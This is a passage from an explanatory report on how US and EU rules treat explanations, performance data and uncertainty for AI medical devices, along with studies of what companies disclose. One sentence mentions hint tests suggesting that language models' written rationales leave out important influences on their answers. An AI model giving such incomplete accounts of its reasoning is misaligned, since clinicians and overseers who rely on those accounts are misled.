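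Under Criterion 4, the FDA asks developers to disclose the reasons for a recommendation and performance data, but only limited information about uncertainty. Developers should warn doctors when a laboratory result is missing, for example, but the FDA's recommendations do not include a confidence score. The FDA also does not routinely ask for proof that doctors use the information well, and says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". In the Michigan trial of biased models, clinicians who could see heatmaps still did worse with those models than without AI, which challenges the assumption that doctors will use such information well.

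### Why software that reads images is always a device

Software that analyses a medical image fails Criterion 1, so good explanations can't exempt it from device regulation. The FDA's definition of a medical image covers X-rays, scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin, even if they weren't taken for a medical purpose. An interpretable image model of the kind Rudin favours would therefore need the same authorisation as a black box. Software that reads a continuous stream of measurements also fails Criterion 1, so a system like Prescience would not be exempt either.

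The line between exempt and regulated software is less clear when one program uses another's results. The FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information, so software that works from the report can be exempt. It also counts a summary of what an authorised detection program found, such as the number of marks it made on an image. An exempt tool could therefore base its advice on another AI system's false marks. The doctor could review the basis of that advice and see how many marks there were, but she would have to open the image to check whether they were correct.

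Software that advises patients is also a device, because Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to professionals. A melanoma app for the public would therefore fail two criteria.

### What the FDA wants to know about AI devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

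The FDA's draft guidance mainly concerns performance. It recommends that labels describe the data behind the model, its accuracy, and how that accuracy varies with patients' age, sex, race and severity of disease. Labels should give a confidence interval for every estimate and describe known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease that hardly appeared in the training data. Information about error rates may also matter in court, since it helped the radiologist in the experiment with mock jurors.

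The results for subgroups may be too imprecise to reveal a problem. The FDA asks for a reasonable number of patients from each subgroup, but doesn't ask for enough to allow a statistically reliable test unless the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Suppose a study includes 20 women over 80 with pneumonia and the device detects it in 16 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. A hospital couldn't tell from this whether the device works as well for these women as for other patients.

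The draft also covers how developers can make a device's accuracy look better than it is by leaving out images that the device rejects as poor quality. In an invented example, two skin apps use the same diagnostic model on 1,000 photographs. The first accepts them all and gets 880 right, an accuracy of 88%. The second rejects 200 difficult photographs and gets 760 of the other 800 right, an apparent accuracy of 95%. The FDA recommends checking what the accuracy would be if the model had failed on every rejected image. For the second app, it would be 76%.

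The same caution applies to systems that withhold doubtful answers. Dolezal and colleagues reported their lung-cancer model's accuracy both for all patients and for those with high-confidence predictions. A pathologist who saw only the second figure on a label would know how far to trust a confident answer, but not how often the model would fail to give one.

The draft covers uncertainty more broadly than Criterion 4 does. Developers should describe the statistical confidence of predictions in their public summaries, where this applies. They may also need to measure how much the output changes when someone repeats a test on the same patient. But the draft does not generally require a device to show the clinician a confidence score for each patient.

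The FDA treats explanations as optional. It accepts that they can make a model more transparent, but warns that poorly designed ones could "significantly mislead users". Developers who provide explanations should test them with the intended users. The FDA also concedes that a complex neural network may be impossible to explain well enough for users to fully understand the basis of its recommendations. This view is much closer to the position of Ghassemi and colleagues than to the assumption behind Criterion 4.

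### Testing the clinician and the device together

For devices that help clinicians interpret medical images, the FDA's draft says the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares clinicians using the device with clinicians working alone, or sometimes with another device. This is a strength of the draft, because a device that is accurate by itself can still mislead its users.

But the comparison measures only whether the device improves clinicians' overall performance. It would have made the liver-cancer assistant look harmless, even though its wrong advice did damage. To show whether a heatmap helped users catch errors, developers would also have to test a group that sees the prediction without the heatmap, and report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

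The draft comes closer to this in its advice on usability, which is to test whether users can find, understand and apply important information when they make clinical decisions. For a complex device, the FDA suggests a clinical study that records how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next. Such a study could show whether doctors reject bad advice, though perhaps only if the AI made enough errors during it. The FDA expects formal testing of this kind when a user's mistake could cause serious harm, but developers can choose whether to include it for other risks.

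The FDA's evidence that transparency helps is less convincing. The agency cites findings that suitable information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and that a **model card**, a short standard summary of a model, can increase users' trust and understanding. But the experiments with written explanations showed that people can be more willing to use a device without becoming better at noticing its mistakes.

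According to the FDA, telling users that a device poses a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control that risk. A company whose device often misses cancer in dense breasts, for example, might have to improve the device or restrict its use instead of adding a warning to the label.

Performance can also fall after a device reaches the market, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner. The FDA encourages developers to monitor for this but generally does not require a monitoring plan when they apply to market a device as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a common type of application. Clinicians may therefore learn from a label how well a device worked in its original test, but not whether it still works that well.

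None of this settles what developers of language models should disclose. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they reach the market. Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027. Afolabi's hint tests suggest that this guidance should cover whether written rationales leave out important influences on a model's answer.

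### Joint principles and the rule for health records

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under the principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations to the people who need the information, when they need it. Developers should also explain the model's logic when that information is available. A developer with an accurate black box can therefore follow the principles without giving reasons for each output.

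The principles, which are not binding, recommend designing information around its users but don't set a test that users must pass. They build on an earlier non-binding set from 2021, in which the same regulators asked developers to focus on the performance of the human and the AI together.

A separate American rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records, including some that the FDA does not regulate. The health department finalised it in December 2023, and it took effect for these tools at the start of 2025. Companies that sell certified record software must give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include its intended use, its training data, how well it performed in tests and whether anyone has tested it on outside data.

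With this information, a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model could have checked whether an independent test existed. But the rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require an outside test, a reason for each prediction, or evidence that clinicians read the 31 items. A description of the training data might help a hospital committee choose software, but it is of little use to a nurse answering an alarm.

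In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. If it did, hospitals would have to get the information through their contracts with suppliers or from published studies.

### Explanation and oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. The Act classifies most AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Developers of these systems must give users instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also help users interpret the output.

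Developers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. These requirements come closer than most rules to describing what clinicians need to do. But awareness of automation bias may not help much, since training in critical evaluation did not protect the doctors in the first Pakistani trial from planted errors.

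The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist can't answer. Ankolekar argues that the Act gives patients legal grounds to seek an explanation but doesn't specify what a meaningful one would contain.

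The EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation only when a high-risk system is used for one of a particular list of purposes, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than because its use is on that list, so the right does not cover it. Where the right does apply, the hospital must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it need not trace the model's calculation.

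Patients may also turn to Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. This right seldom applies, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. As Ankolekar points out, the human oversight that should protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. That oversight provides little protection when the doctor merely accepts the software's answer.

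Ankolekar proposes telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then question patients on these points to test whether the explanation worked, rather than whether someone had provided it. Regulators could ask for similar tests of explanations for clinicians, but those tests would have to include wrong advice, because a doctor can understand a heatmap and still follow a mistaken diagnosis.

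### Reasons, performance or uncertainty?

The rules are most similar on performance data. They differ on the other two kinds of information, and none generally requires an experiment in which clinicians receive wrong advice.

| | Reasons | Performance data | Uncertainty | Evidence that clinicians use the information well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption (FDA's reading) | Yes | Yes | Partly: problems with the patient's data | Usability tests in some cases |
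| FDA draft on AI devices | Optional, but tested if shown | Yes, including subgroups | Yes, mostly for the device as a whole | Reader studies for most imaging aids, and some usability tests |
| Joint principles of 2024 | When available | Yes | Partly: known limitations | No set test |
| US health-records rule | No reasons for individual predictions | Yes, including any outside tests | Little | Only references to existing studies |
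| EU AI Act | Partly: help with interpreting the output | Yes | Partly: known risks and limits | Design for oversight, but no set experiment |

Software under the US exemption must provide the most explanation but receives the least official scrutiny, because the FDA does not review it before sale. This would make sense if clinicians reliably used explanations to catch errors, but experiments give little evidence that they do. Most of those experiments, however, tested heatmaps, boxes and short rationales rather than the fuller documentation that the FDA describes.

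### What companies actually publish

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers scored the FDA's public summaries for 1,012 AI devices already on sale, giving one point for each of 17 items reported, such as the source of the training data and the device's accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the regulators published their principles in 2021.

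Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found similar gaps in the summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 46.1% gave detailed performance results. The two samples overlap heavily, so the findings are not independent, but both suggest that a clinician may lack the information she needs to judge whether a device suits her patient.

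European products did little better. Jana Fehr and colleagues (2024) studied 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements for sale. They searched companies' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for answers to 55 questions, giving half a point for a partial answer. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data and the limits of safe use was often missing.

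These scores measure only what is publicly available. Regulators receive confidential documents, and a hospital may get more information from the company before it buys. Many of the devices also reached the market before the newer recommendations existed, so low scores don't necessarily mean that a company broke a rule or sold an inaccurate product. But clinicians are unlikely to have the confidential documents, and independent researchers can't check the claims in them.

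Hospitals would learn more about accuracy if companies scored higher, but not necessarily more about how doctors respond to errors. A company could report all 17 items without ever having shown a radiologist its heatmap alongside a wrong diagnosis.
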